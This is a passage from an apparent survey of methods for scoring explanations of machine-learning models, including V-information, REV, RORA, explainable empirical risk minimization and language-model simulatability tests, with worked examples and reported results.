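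Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions, such as whether to order a biopsy. They prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the features and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them. Such an explanation contains no new facts, so it can help only people who have not drawn every conclusion they could from what they already have.

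In practice, users often have the relevant information but still need help seeing what matters in it. A loan officer, for example, may have the applicant's whole file. If the user signal stood for that whole file, every explanation of the model's decision would score zero bits.

Guo and colleagues also use the decisions people make without an explanation to measure what they have already worked out. They calculate how well an ideal reasoner could do with those decisions alone, then how much better it could do if it also had the explanation. The method therefore relies on evidence of how users behave instead of a description of what they know.

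They applied this measure to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, participants captured only about a fifth of the improvement theoretically available from the text, so explanations could still help a lot. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and nearly all the explanations added almost nothing to what participants' unaided judgements already contained.

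The results mostly fit this analysis. Explanations changed accuracy on the product reviews by between −2 and +1 percentage points. On the hotel reviews, heatmaps of important words raised it by 10 points and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. But random heatmaps also raised it, by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so they would have no value of their own under this score. They may have helped by making people read more carefully.

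### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop the assumption of perfect reasoning. They represent the user by a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules that the user is able to apply. The user's uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any rule in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

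Here f[x](y) is the probability that rule f gives to the true outcome y after seeing x. V-information is how much this uncertainty falls when the user sees X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible rule. V must let the user ignore X, which guarantees that V-information is never negative. A single case can still have a negative value, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets as a sign that the model would have done better to ignore the input.

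Encryption shows how V-information differs from mutual information. A message and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, because an ideal reasoner could break the code. For a reader who can't break it, the encrypted version has almost no V-information about those plans. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although in the ordinary theory processing a message can never add information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this as making existing information more usable. An explanation can likewise make information about a model more usable, so it can help a user who already has all the facts.

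The family can also prevent infinite scores. Suppose the user can apply only linear rules whose predictions have a fixed variance of ½. Xu and colleagues prove that V-information then equals the variance that the best linear rule explains. In the earlier example, using natural logarithms and allowing for what each user knows, learning x₁ scores 4 for B. Learning both x₂ and x₃ scores 2 for A instead of infinity. The fixed variance is still a free parameter, and setting it to 1 would halve these scores.

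A linear family would give x₁ no value if the model were ŷ = x₁². This was an error for the regression, but here it is the right answer for a user who can reason only in straight lines. It is hard to know which rules a real user can apply. In practice, researchers usually choose a type of neural network that is easy to train, without testing whether the patterns it learns easily are also easy for the intended user. Xu and colleagues show that the score can be estimated reliably from data if the family is not too complex, whereas ordinary mutual information is hard to estimate when there are many features.

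### Scoring written explanations

In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) use V-information to score explanations written by a person or a language model. The score is meant to reward explanations that add something beyond the question and answer. For comparison, they construct a vacuous explanation, b, that combines the question and answer into a single statement. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator".

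They train two language models to predict the answer y. One, g′, sees only b, and the other, g, sees both b and the real explanation r. The score is

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

If g′ gives the answer a probability of 50% and g gives it 80%, the score is 0.47 with natural logarithms. If the explanation lowers the probability to 20%, the score is −0.92.

Chen and colleagues tested the score on everyday questions with explanations from four sources. Crowdworkers rated how much the explanation added to the question and answer in 230 examples from each source.

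| Source of the explanation | Average REV |
|---|---|
| People | 0.794 |
| A model given the correct answer | 0.781 |
| A model that answered first and then explained | 0.584 |
| A model that explained first and then answered | 0.560 |

The crowdworkers ranked the four sources in the same order. Two older scores, based on accuracy, reversed the last two sources. Replacing the evaluating model with three other types changed the scores but not the order.

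A false explanation can get a high score, because the score measures how well an explanation supports the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. GPT-3 answered 77% of a set of questions correctly and LaMDA, a Google language model, answered 59% correctly, but their explanations had similar average scores (0.92 and 0.99).

Length may also affect the score. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found a correlation of 0.895 between the V-information of explanations and their average length across datasets from several kinds of task. This may be because longer explanations contain more information, but V-information has no term for the time it takes to read them.

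A more basic problem is that b already contains the answer, so if g′ can read it there, a good explanation can add nothing. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that the score failed on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The table compares the score with the paper's alternative.

| Explanation | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts chosen by people | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 |
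| Question and answer in one sentence | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.147 | 0.038 |

REV gave its highest score to explanations that only said "The answer is True" or "The answer is False". To avoid this, RORA first trains a small model to guess the answer from the explanation alone. The words this model relies on probably give the answer away, so RORA creates versions of the explanation with those words rewritten to suit other answers. It then trains an evaluating model that has to work equally well on all versions and so cannot depend on those words. RORA's scores for individual explanations had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV.

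RORA also has free parameters. The evaluator must choose how strongly a word has to give away the answer before it is rewritten, and how heavily to penalise the evaluating model for relying on such words. Jiang and colleagues found that the ranking was stable over a wide range of settings, but that a very heavy penalty pushed all the scores towards zero.

The two methods also differ in what they assume the reader knows. RORA measures what an explanation adds for someone who has read the question, while REV measures what it adds to a sentence that combines the question and answer. Jiang and colleagues found that an explanation that only repeated the question had a REV score of 0.436. They object that human readers always see the question before judging an explanation. In Jung and Nardelli's terms, the two methods use different user signals.

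### Counting the questions an explanation can answer

Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, start from what users might want to know instead of what they already know. They draw on the philosopher Peter Achinstein, for whom explaining means answering questions with the intention of producing understanding. Their degree of explainability measures how much a text has to say in answer to a fixed set of general questions. It works like this:

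1. List the aspects that need explaining, such as "angina" and "stroke" for a system that predicts heart disease.
2. Combine each aspect with question words such as "why", "how", "what" and "who", to get questions like "What is angina?"
3. Split the text into short statements.
4. For each question, use a language model to estimate how relevant each statement about that aspect is as an answer. Discard duplicates and statements with a relevance below 0.15.
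5. Add up the relevance of the remaining statements for each question, then average over all aspects and question words.

For example, one sentence about the cause of angina scored 0.29 on a list of six heart-related aspects. It scored highest on questions about causes and effects and zero on "who" and "when" questions.

This score uses no information about the user, so a cardiologist and a patient get the same result, even though the cardiologist could already answer every question. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) justifies general questions as the only ones available when nothing is known about the user's knowledge or goals. Sovrano and Vitali give every question the same weight and suggest that this is probably the only objective option. But they also cite evidence that "why" questions matter most to users, so equal weighting is as much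 a choice as any other weighting.

Two user studies tested the score. In one, 103 people recruited online took a quiz about a system that had refused someone a loan. Of these, 51 saw a standard page with the decision and the factors that would have changed it. The other 52 could also click on terms to open summaries drawn from 58 web pages. In the other study, 89 students took a quiz about a system that predicts heart disease. They saw either a similar standard page or one of three versions with extra material from 103 web pages. One version was a static document of more than 50 pages, and the other two were interactive.

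| System | Score of the standard page | Score with the extra material |
|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | 1.19 | 18.75 |
| Heart disease | 0.21 | 21.59 |

People with the extra material did significantly better on the loan quiz (p = 0.007) and, with all three versions, on the heart quiz (p between 0.0002 and 0.02). But these comparisons included only questions that people could not answer from the standard page, which were five of the seven about loans and 15 of the 18 about heart disease. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021), the original report of the loan study, says that the five loan questions were designed to require looking at two or three of the extra summaries. The studies therefore show that people answer more questions correctly when the answers are available, but not that the score can distinguish between two texts that both contain them.

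The score is a sum over statements, so adding more relevant text tends to raise it, however long the result takes to read. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that the score has no maximum and does not check whether the text is true, and that systems with equally high scores can differ in how well they work for people. They recommend it as a cheap check during development, not as a full replacement for user studies.

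The score depends heavily on the list of aspects. In an earlier test, Sovrano and Vitali scored the standard heart disease page on five aspects that the system was built to explain, such as the patient's risk and the factors behind it, and got 1.49. When they took the aspects from the quiz instead, which also asked about subjects like smoking and stroke, the page scored 0.21.

Weighting the questions by what a particular user wants to know would make the score depend on the user again, but it would make little difference here because the scores for different questions are so close. With the earlier list of aspects, the loan page scored 1.53 for "why", 1.46 for "where" and 1.41 for "whose", although an applicant who has just been refused a loan would find the page much more useful for answering "why" than the other two. This suggests that the language model was mostly detecting whether statements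 were on the right subject, not whether they answered the question.

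## Training a model to surprise its user less

Jung and Nardelli keep the model fixed and look for facts that would make its predictions less uncertain for a particular user. Zhang, Jung and colleagues use a similar measure to change the model itself, in a method called explainable empirical risk minimization (EERM). Ordinary training minimises empirical risk, the average loss on the training examples. EERM also aims to make the predictions easy for the user to anticipate.

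Its score is C − H(ŷ | u), where H is the remaining uncertainty about the prediction ŷ for someone who knows the user signal u. The signal could be an answer to a survey, the presence of a word that the user associates with hate speech, or a recording of brain activity while the user looks at an image. A model scores well if it makes similar predictions for examples with similar signals. EERM produces no explanations, because the user is supposed to anticipate the predictions without them.

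Training can either penalize H with weight λ or require it to be at most η. Zhang and colleagues set the constant C, which has no effect on training, so that the model from ordinary training scores zero. This makes scores hard to compare between users, since that model scores zero however well the user can predict it.

### The linear version

For linear models, where H is half the logarithm of a variance, Zhang and colleagues penalise the variance itself. It is the part of the variation in the predictions that the signal can't account for, and they estimate it by finding the multiple of u that comes closest to the predictions. With y as the correct answer, the algorithm chooses the model's weights, together with a number α, to minimise the sum over all training examples of

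(y − ŷ)² + λ(ŷ − αu)²

The user has to provide signals only for the training examples, because the trained model makes predictions from the features alone.

Rearranging this objective shows what the model learns. If α is fixed, the objective equals

(1 + λ)(ŷ − t)² + a term that doesn't depend on ŷ, where t = (y + λαu) / (1 + λ)

Training therefore fits the model to t, a blend of the correct answer and the user's view, αu. Suppose the day's highest temperature was 20 degrees and the user's view was 14. The model learns to predict 17 if λ = 1 and 16 if λ = 2.

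The blend can improve accuracy if the recorded answers are noisy. If the thermometer and the user make independent errors of equal variance, the average of the two has half that variance. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest that an expert's signals may help a model do better on new data. But a user with a consistent bias would pass some of it on to the model.

### Asking users to guess

Jung's textbook *Federated Learning* (2025) describes a more direct version. The user guesses the model's prediction for a set of cases, and the penalty is the average squared gap between guess and prediction. The method doesn't require the correct answers for these cases. The textbook notes that using this penalty is equivalent to adding the cases to the training data with the user's guesses as labels. *Engineering Trustworthy AI* (Pfau and Jung, 2024) makes the same connection.

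The main difference is that the textbook's penalty has no α, so it uses the user's guesses without rescaling them. Suppose the best model is ŷ = 0.8x, but the user always guesses 0.2x. In EERM, α = 4 scales the guesses to match the model's predictions exactly, so the penalty is zero and the model stays the same. With the textbook's penalty and λ = 1, the model becomes ŷ = 0.5x.

EERM would also count a user who always guessed −0.8x as having no uncertainty, because α can be negative. This makes sense if the user knows how their guesses relate to the model's predictions and can correct them. Otherwise, the score would be perfect even though every guess had the wrong sign.

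A model that copies the user would trivially minimize the textbook's penalty, since its predictions would never surprise them, but they would have no reason to consult it. The user's guesses also have to be collected before training, when there is no finished model to guess about. The score doesn't account for the possibility that users might guess much better after a week with the model.

### Different users, different models

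The earlier example with three independent features shows how EERM adapts a model to its user. Suppose the correct answer is 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, user A knows x₁, and user B knows x₂. Ordinary training would find the exact formula. The table shows what EERM does with λ = 1.

| Training | Model | Variance the user can't account for | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 2 for A, 5 for B | 0 |
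| EERM for A | 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ | 0.5 for A | 0.5 |
| EERM for B | x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃ | 1.25 for B | 1.25 |

The model keeps its full weight on the feature the user knows and halves its weights on the others. Jung and Nardelli's method would tell A the value of x₂ or x₃. EERM instead makes the model depend less on both, so A's score improves even though A has learned nothing.

With one feature, the limit caps the weight on x, and it changes nothing if the ordinary weight is already below the cap.

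Suppose x and y each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Ordinary training then gives x a weight of 0.8, and the average squared error is 0.36. Setting η to ln 0.4 limits the standard deviation of the predictions to at most 0.4 for someone who knows the user signal u. The result depends on how closely u is correlated with x.

| Correlation between u and x | Largest weight allowed | Weight used | Average squared error |
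|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The same data and the same limit therefore produce different models for different users. Any correlation above about 0.87 leaves the model unchanged.

The second row includes the case where the user's signal is the correct answer, y, since y has a correlation of 0.8 with x. This user already knows everything the model is trained to predict, but still gets a less accurate model than ordinary training would produce. The model's errors surprise the user, and with only one feature, training can make those errors easier to anticipate only by shrinking the predictions.

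### Shrinking without understanding

With an uncorrelated signal, the limit cuts the weight from 0.8 to 0.4, which halves every prediction's distance from the average. This lowers H by ln 2. But the user still cannot tell which predictions will be high and which will be low. If a bank used the model only to rank applicants, their order would not change.

Shrinking the predictions would not increase the mutual information between the signal and the prediction, because halving every prediction lowers the user's uncertainty by the same amount with and without the signal. With one feature, the mutual information is the same for every nonzero weight, so training could not increase it. With several features, it could still be higher for a model that relied on what the user knew.

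A score based on mutual information would have a different weakness, because it can be high even when a lot of uncertainty remains. This matters to someone planning a heating budget, who needs to know how far the forecast might be from what they expect. It matters less to someone who only needs to know which of two days will be warmer.

### The decision-tree version

For decision trees, Zhang and colleagues use the limit. They consider yes-or-no predictions and a yes-or-no user signal, such as whether a message contains a certain keyword. The algorithm works like this:

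1. Round η up to a whole number, d.
2. Divide the training examples into those with u = 1 and those with u = 0.
3. Fit a separate tree to each group, with no more than d tests on any path.
4. Join the two trees with a first test that checks u.

The user already knows the result of the first test. Each later test has two possible results, so d later tests can add at most d bits of uncertainty. If η is zero, each group gets a single fixed answer, and the user can predict the model perfectly from the signal. Unlike the linear version, the finished tree needs a user signal for every new case. A program can check for a keyword, but surveying the user each time would be impractical.

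Rounding up can break the limit. For example, if η = 1.5, the algorithm allows two tests, and its estimate of the uncertainty is then two bits. Rounding down would avoid this.

A more serious problem is that a yes-or-no prediction never has more than one bit of entropy, however many tests lead to it. A limit of one bit or more on the true entropy therefore rules out no trees. The algorithm restricts the tree only because it uses depth as a proxy for entropy. Like average path length, depth measures how complex the tree is, not how uncertain its predictions are.

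A model that is easier to predict can be harder to follow. A decision tree with one test after the user signal might approve half the applicants in each group, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. A tree with five tests might approve only 1% of each group, which leaves 0.08 bits. The deeper tree is much easier to predict, since a user who always guessed "reject" would be right 99% of the time. But it would be harder to follow for anyone who wanted to know why the other 1% were approved.

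### Penalty or limit

Zhang and colleagues say that the penalty and the limit give the same solutions if λ and η are chosen to match. In the linear version, this is true for any one user, but the matching λ depends on the user. In the one-feature example, a limit of ln 0.4 corresponds to λ = 1 for the user with an uncorrelated signal and to λ = 0 for the user whose signal has a correlation of 0.9. Using λ = 1 for both users lowers the weight for the better-informed user from 0.80 to 0.67, while the limit would leave it at 0.80.

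A limit on uncertainty sets the same maximum for every user, whereas a penalty applies the same trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty, which can leave some users more uncertain than others. A regulator who wanted every customer to be able to anticipate a decision to a certain standard would therefore prefer a limit.

For other kinds of model, there may be no matching λ. Suppose the best trees of each depth have these error rates:

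| Depth | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 8% |

A limit of two levels selects the middle tree. No penalty of λ percentage points per level can select it, because it beats the shallower tree only if λ is below 2 and the deeper tree only if λ is above 10.

*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) states that, in general, varying the weights in a sum of objectives may not find every best trade-off unless the problem is convex. In a convex problem, the curve of best trade-offs has no dents like the one at depth 2. Linear regression with a variance penalty is convex, but training a neural network generally isn't.

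*Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example with a smooth curve. A single number x, between zero and a right angle, determines both the loss, cos x, and the quantity to be limited, sin x. If sin x can be at most 0.6, the lowest possible loss is 0.8, but no penalty weight produces this solution. A weight below 1 gives a loss of 0 and sin x = 1, its maximum, while a weight above 1 gives a loss of 1 and sin x = 0, its minimum.

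Even when a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it can take several training runs. In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues wanted a neural network with at least half its weights equal to zero. They needed seven full training runs to find a penalty that met this requirement without removing far more weights than necessary.

They recommend adjusting the penalty during training instead. After each step, the algorithm changes λ by an amount proportional to

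H(ŷ | u) − η

and never lets it fall below zero. (Ramirez and colleagues did not apply this to EERM, but the rule is the same for any quantity with an upper limit.) The penalty grows while the model is too unpredictable and shrinks when there is room to spare. This removes λ from the list of free parameters, though someone still has to choose η and how quickly λ changes. On the example with cos x and sin x, the method found the right solution only with a modified update rule that damped its swings.

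Ramirez and colleagues also argue that developers are easier to hold to a limit than to a penalty. A developer who lowers λ can describe the change as routine tuning, but raising η openly weakens a stated requirement. They accept that a penalty may suit a preference people are willing to trade away, and that a model can meet a limit on its training data but exceed it on new data.

### Rescaling the uncertainty

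Zhang and colleagues claim that rescaling H only relabels λ and η. This is true when the requirement is an upper limit on H. For example, requiring the variance to be at most 0.16 is the same as requiring the standard deviation to be at most 0.4 or H to be at most ln 0.4.

For a penalty, the choice matters. The table shows the weight on x in the one-feature example when λ = 1.

| Penalty | Uncorrelated signal | Signal with a correlation of 0.9 |
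|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| H (half the logarithm of the variance) | 0 | 0 |

Changing λ can correct the difference between variance and standard deviation for one user, but not for both at once. With the standard deviation as the penalty, λ = 0.8 brings the weight for the uncorrelated signal back to 0.40, but the weight for the better-informed user is then 0.63 instead of 0.67.

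With H as the penalty, no positive λ gives a best weight between 0 and 0.8, because the constant forecast always wins.

Training might not find this solution, because most algorithms improve a model in small steps. With λ = 0.24, an algorithm that started from the ordinary weight of 0.8 would stop at 0.6, where a small step in either direction makes the objective worse. One that started below 0.2 would end up at zero, so the starting point becomes another free parameter. When λ is above 0.32, the weight falls to zero wherever it starts.

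With one feature, using H would also give every user the same model. H is then the logarithm of the weight plus a number that depends on the user signal but not on the model, and that number, like C, has no effect on training. With the variance, the signal multiplies the penalty instead of adding to it, so it still affects training. Zhang and colleagues treat the change of formula as irrelevant, but in this case it determines whether the method is personalised.

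They also say the relabelling doesn't matter because they choose λ using the data. But the usual way to do this is to pick the value that gives the most accurate predictions on examples held back from training. That may be a good way to prevent overfitting, but it doesn't measure how much uncertainty a user can tolerate.

### Units and averages

The limit also depends on the units. For a temperature forecast, η = 0 allows a standard deviation of one degree. One degree Fahrenheit is only 0.56 degrees Celsius, so the same η is stricter when the forecast is in Fahrenheit. The variance penalty doesn't have this problem if the loss is the squared error, because changing the units multiplies the penalty and the loss by the same factor.

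The formula for H also affects how strict a given η is. Zhang and colleagues omit a constant of about 1.42 from the entropy of a normal distribution. This makes no difference when H is a penalty, but applying η = ln 0.4 to the full formula would set a much tighter limit. With an uncorrelated signal, the weight would fall from 0.40 to 0.10, and the error would rise from 0.52 to 0.85.

The linear algorithm also assumes that the predictions and signals both average zero, because it can multiply a signal by α but can't add a constant to it. Suppose the model predicts 0, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius on three days, and the user expects exactly these temperatures. The estimated variance is zero. If the user gives the same expectations in Fahrenheit, as 32, 50 and 68, the estimate rises to 25.1, although the user knows just as much. Subtracting the average from each set of numbers first would keep the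 estimate at zero.

### Experiments with constructed users

In the test on Finnish weather records from 2020 and 2021, the model had to predict the day's highest temperature. The user signal was that temperature plus random noise. In the 2024 journal version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues used noise with standard deviations of 0, 5, 7.5 and 10 to represent users with different levels of knowledge.

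As the limit became stricter, the weight on the lowest temperature shrank and the error grew. For the same limit, noisier signals led to larger errors. Both results follow from the one-feature formula the researchers used to calculate the weights, so the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't test whether it helps anyone. The simulated user whose signal had no noise already knew the highest temperature, so they didn't need a forecast.

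The journal version adds a score for choosing a compromise between accuracy and explainability. The score is the harmonic mean of 1 minus the loss and 1 minus H, with the loss and H first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it is low if either number being averaged is low. But H has no minimum for a continuous prediction, so someone must decide where its scale starts. In the one-feature example with an uncorrelated signal, the best compromise is a weight of about 0.25 if the scale starts at a weight of 0.1, and about 0.19 if it starts at 0.01.

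The other experiment used about 25,000 tweets that people had rated as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The model had to predict whether most raters had chosen one of the first two categories. The user signal recorded whether a tweet contained any of the five words that appeared most often in such tweets. With η = 2 bits, the decision-tree version was 92.9% accurate on the roughly 10% of tweets held back for testing.

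This figure is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of an unrestricted tree, which would show how much the limit reduced accuracy. They also don't report the accuracy of the five keywords alone, which is needed to see how much the extra tests added.

Both user signals were constructed from the data, including the correct answers, rather than collected from people. Neither version of the paper reports a test of whether users could anticipate models trained this way better than ordinary ones. The journal version lists user studies as future work. Pfau and Jung also discuss the idea, as does Jung's textbook, but neither discussion reports any user studies.

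*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) presents a different explainability penalty, ExpO, and tests it on people. ExpO trains a model so that simple explanations of its behaviour around each input are more reliable. Participants adjusted a model's inputs to change the price it predicted, using explanations of how much each adjustment should matter. They needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with an ordinary one (p = 0.001). They also found the ExpO model's explanations more useful.

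A similar test of EERM would have to allow for shrinking. People asked to guess a model's temperature forecasts would probably make smaller errors if the forecasts were all close to the average, even if they understood the model no better. Asking them which of two days had the warmer forecast would avoid this problem.

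## Language models as stand-ins for users

Asking people to guess a model's outputs is slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model do the guessing. They call this automated simulatability. It usually works like this:

1. The model under test answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. Another language model, the simulator, receives the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts how the first model will answer for a slightly different patient.
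3. The simulator makes the same prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The evaluator checks both predictions against the first model's real answer.

The score is the simulator's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them (the no-explanation baseline), measured over many cases. The simulator takes the place of the user, so the information it already has affects the score.

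### From people to language models

The before-and-after design comes from experiments on people. In the forward test of *Evaluating Explainable AI*, participants studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. Their improvement measured the effect of the explanations plus any benefit from studying the examples twice.

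In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) scored written explanations by having T5, a Google language model, predict the answers of the model being explained. T5 had to predict the answer to the same question that the explanation was about, so an explanation could reveal the answer. For example, one question was what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and "exhaustion" was a possible answer. The explanation was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted.

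By T5's estimate, even explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Hase and colleagues therefore did not treat leaking as a fault, but they wanted to measure what else an explanation contributed. Their correction has three steps:

1. Count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question.
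2. Calculate the average gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations.
3. Take the plain average of the two gains.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the other 10 don't leak and lower it by 10 points. The overall gain is 17 points, but the adjusted score is only 5 because it weights the two groups equally. This keeps leaking explanations from dominating the score but can make it unstable. If 97% of 1,000 explanations leak, the other 30 determine half the score. Lucky guesses also add some error, since a simulator choosing among three answers will get about a third right even from explanations that contain no information.

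Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested explanations on counterfactual inputs. If a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation of a yes-or-no answer. Online workers decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Precision is the share of these implied answers that matched the model's actual ones.

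GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had a precision of about 80%. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then answered "no" when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there. The explanation was reasonable but gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

Precision has no baseline measured without explanations, so a score of 80% doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. It also leaves out follow-up questions that the explanation doesn't settle, which were more than 40% of those written for the yes-or-no task. An explanation could get a perfect score even if it settled only questions almost identical to the original. Chen, Zhong and colleagues therefore added a second measure, generality, which is higher when the settled questions are more varied.

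*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained predictors to simulate users in three specific tasks, including finding bugs in data. It found that the predictors did relatively well when given explanations that also helped people.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, restored the baseline and allowed for how much room it leaves for improvement. Their normalized simulatability gain is

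(accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also scores 0.30, because in both cases the explanations remove 30% of the errors. A fall from 0.90 to 0.85 scores −0.50.

The highest possible score is always 1, but the lowest depends on the baseline, and is −1 when the baseline is 0.50 and −9 when it is 0.90. Averaging the scores from several datasets can therefore give a different result from averaging the accuracies first and then computing one score. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79 on one dataset and falls from 0.90 to 0.85 on another of the same size. The average of the two scores is −0.10, but average accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.82, which gives a score of +0.10. Mayne and colleagues average the accuracies first.

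They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Six of the seven datasets described individuals, such as patients or bank customers, and the models made a yes-or-no prediction about each one. For these datasets, the counterfactual input was another case from the same data that differed in at most two features. This avoids the unrealistic combinations that random edits can produce. The seventh dataset contained moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

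Five simulators predicted the models' answers. Explanations raised their average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model they were predicting, which corresponds to normalized scores of 0.11 to 0.37. The scores varied widely between datasets, from 0.06 on the moral dilemmas to 0.43 on diabetes. On the dilemmas, explanations from one of Google's Gemma models scored −0.30.

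Between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five simulators to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, the model chose to swerve.

A model that answers inconsistently can't reach a score of 1. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a simulator that predicted the most likely answer to every question would score 0.78. The actual score was 0.36, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

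Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained anything specific to the model that wrote them by replacing them with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The scores fell in all five families, with the largest drop, from 0.36 to 0.32, for the GPT-5 models. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacement explanations kept roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of it came from information that another model could supply.

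Some of the gain also came from correcting the simulators' bias toward predicting that a model's answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, simulators wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Telling the simulators how often answers change might have achieved some of this improvement without explanations.

### When the simulator can do without the explanation

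Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found much smaller gains with a different protocol in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They replicated and extended ConSim, a 2025 method for testing whether a simulator can learn to predict a classifier's output from examples. The simulator reads a description of the task, such as identifying someone's occupation from a short biography. It may also see 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, along with explanations. It then predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts that come without explanations.

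The researchers used six datasets of biographies, film reviews, news and emotional messages. They tested feature attributions, written reasons and concept explanations. Concept explanations list words associated with patterns inside the classifier and show whether each pattern supports or opposes a class.

The classifier was wrong on half of the selected texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. But simulators that received only the task description and the class names, and none of the classifier's predictions, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The simulator and the classifier may have found the same texts misleading, or some of the supposedly correct labels may have been wrong.

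Explanations added little to these scores. Concept explanations came in three versions, depending on what else the simulator received. They generally raised accuracy by one to three percentage points for three of the four simulators, but the fourth, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations. The table shows which differences were statistically significant.

| Simulator | Concepts | Attributions | Written reasons |
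|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Better in all three versions | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Better in two versions | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Phi-4 | Better in all three versions | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worse in two versions | Worse | Worse |

Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly classified the texts themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. The clearest evidence comes from the longer film reviews. Given only the task description, every simulator gave the correct label more than 90% of the time, but all of them matched the classifier only about half the time, whatever information they received.

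Simulators scored about the same even when the explanations were irrelevant. For a group of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the "dentist" class with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. Simulators averaged 0.712 with either method. Explicitly telling simulators to imitate the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

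These results do not prove that simulators ignored the explanations. The gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator has more reason to use an explanation. People can also rely on what they already know, and *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes that it is difficult to make sure they use the explanations instead.

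ConSim tries to prevent this shortcut by hiding the class names. "Surgeon" might become "Class_0", so the simulator has to learn what each code means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that merely named the class, such as saying that the classifier chose Class_0 because of the concept "surgeon". This explanation scored 0.022 higher than the best real method and 0.138 higher than the no-explanation baseline. When the class names were visible, it had almost no effect, so it scored well entirely because it revealed what the codes meant. Removing the class names from explanations would not fully solve the problem, because synonyms would reveal them too.

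They make five recommendations:

- Include extra cases where the classifier is wrong, since these separate imitating it from solving the task.
- Compare every method with an explanation that only leaks the label.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples, and report the size of the effect as well as its statistical significance.
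- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator cannot easily solve from its training.

All four simulators were fairly small and did not reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations. Mayne and colleagues found larger gains, which is consistent with this, but the explanations in their test were also easier to use because each concerned a case very similar to the one the simulator had to predict.

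### Agreement with people

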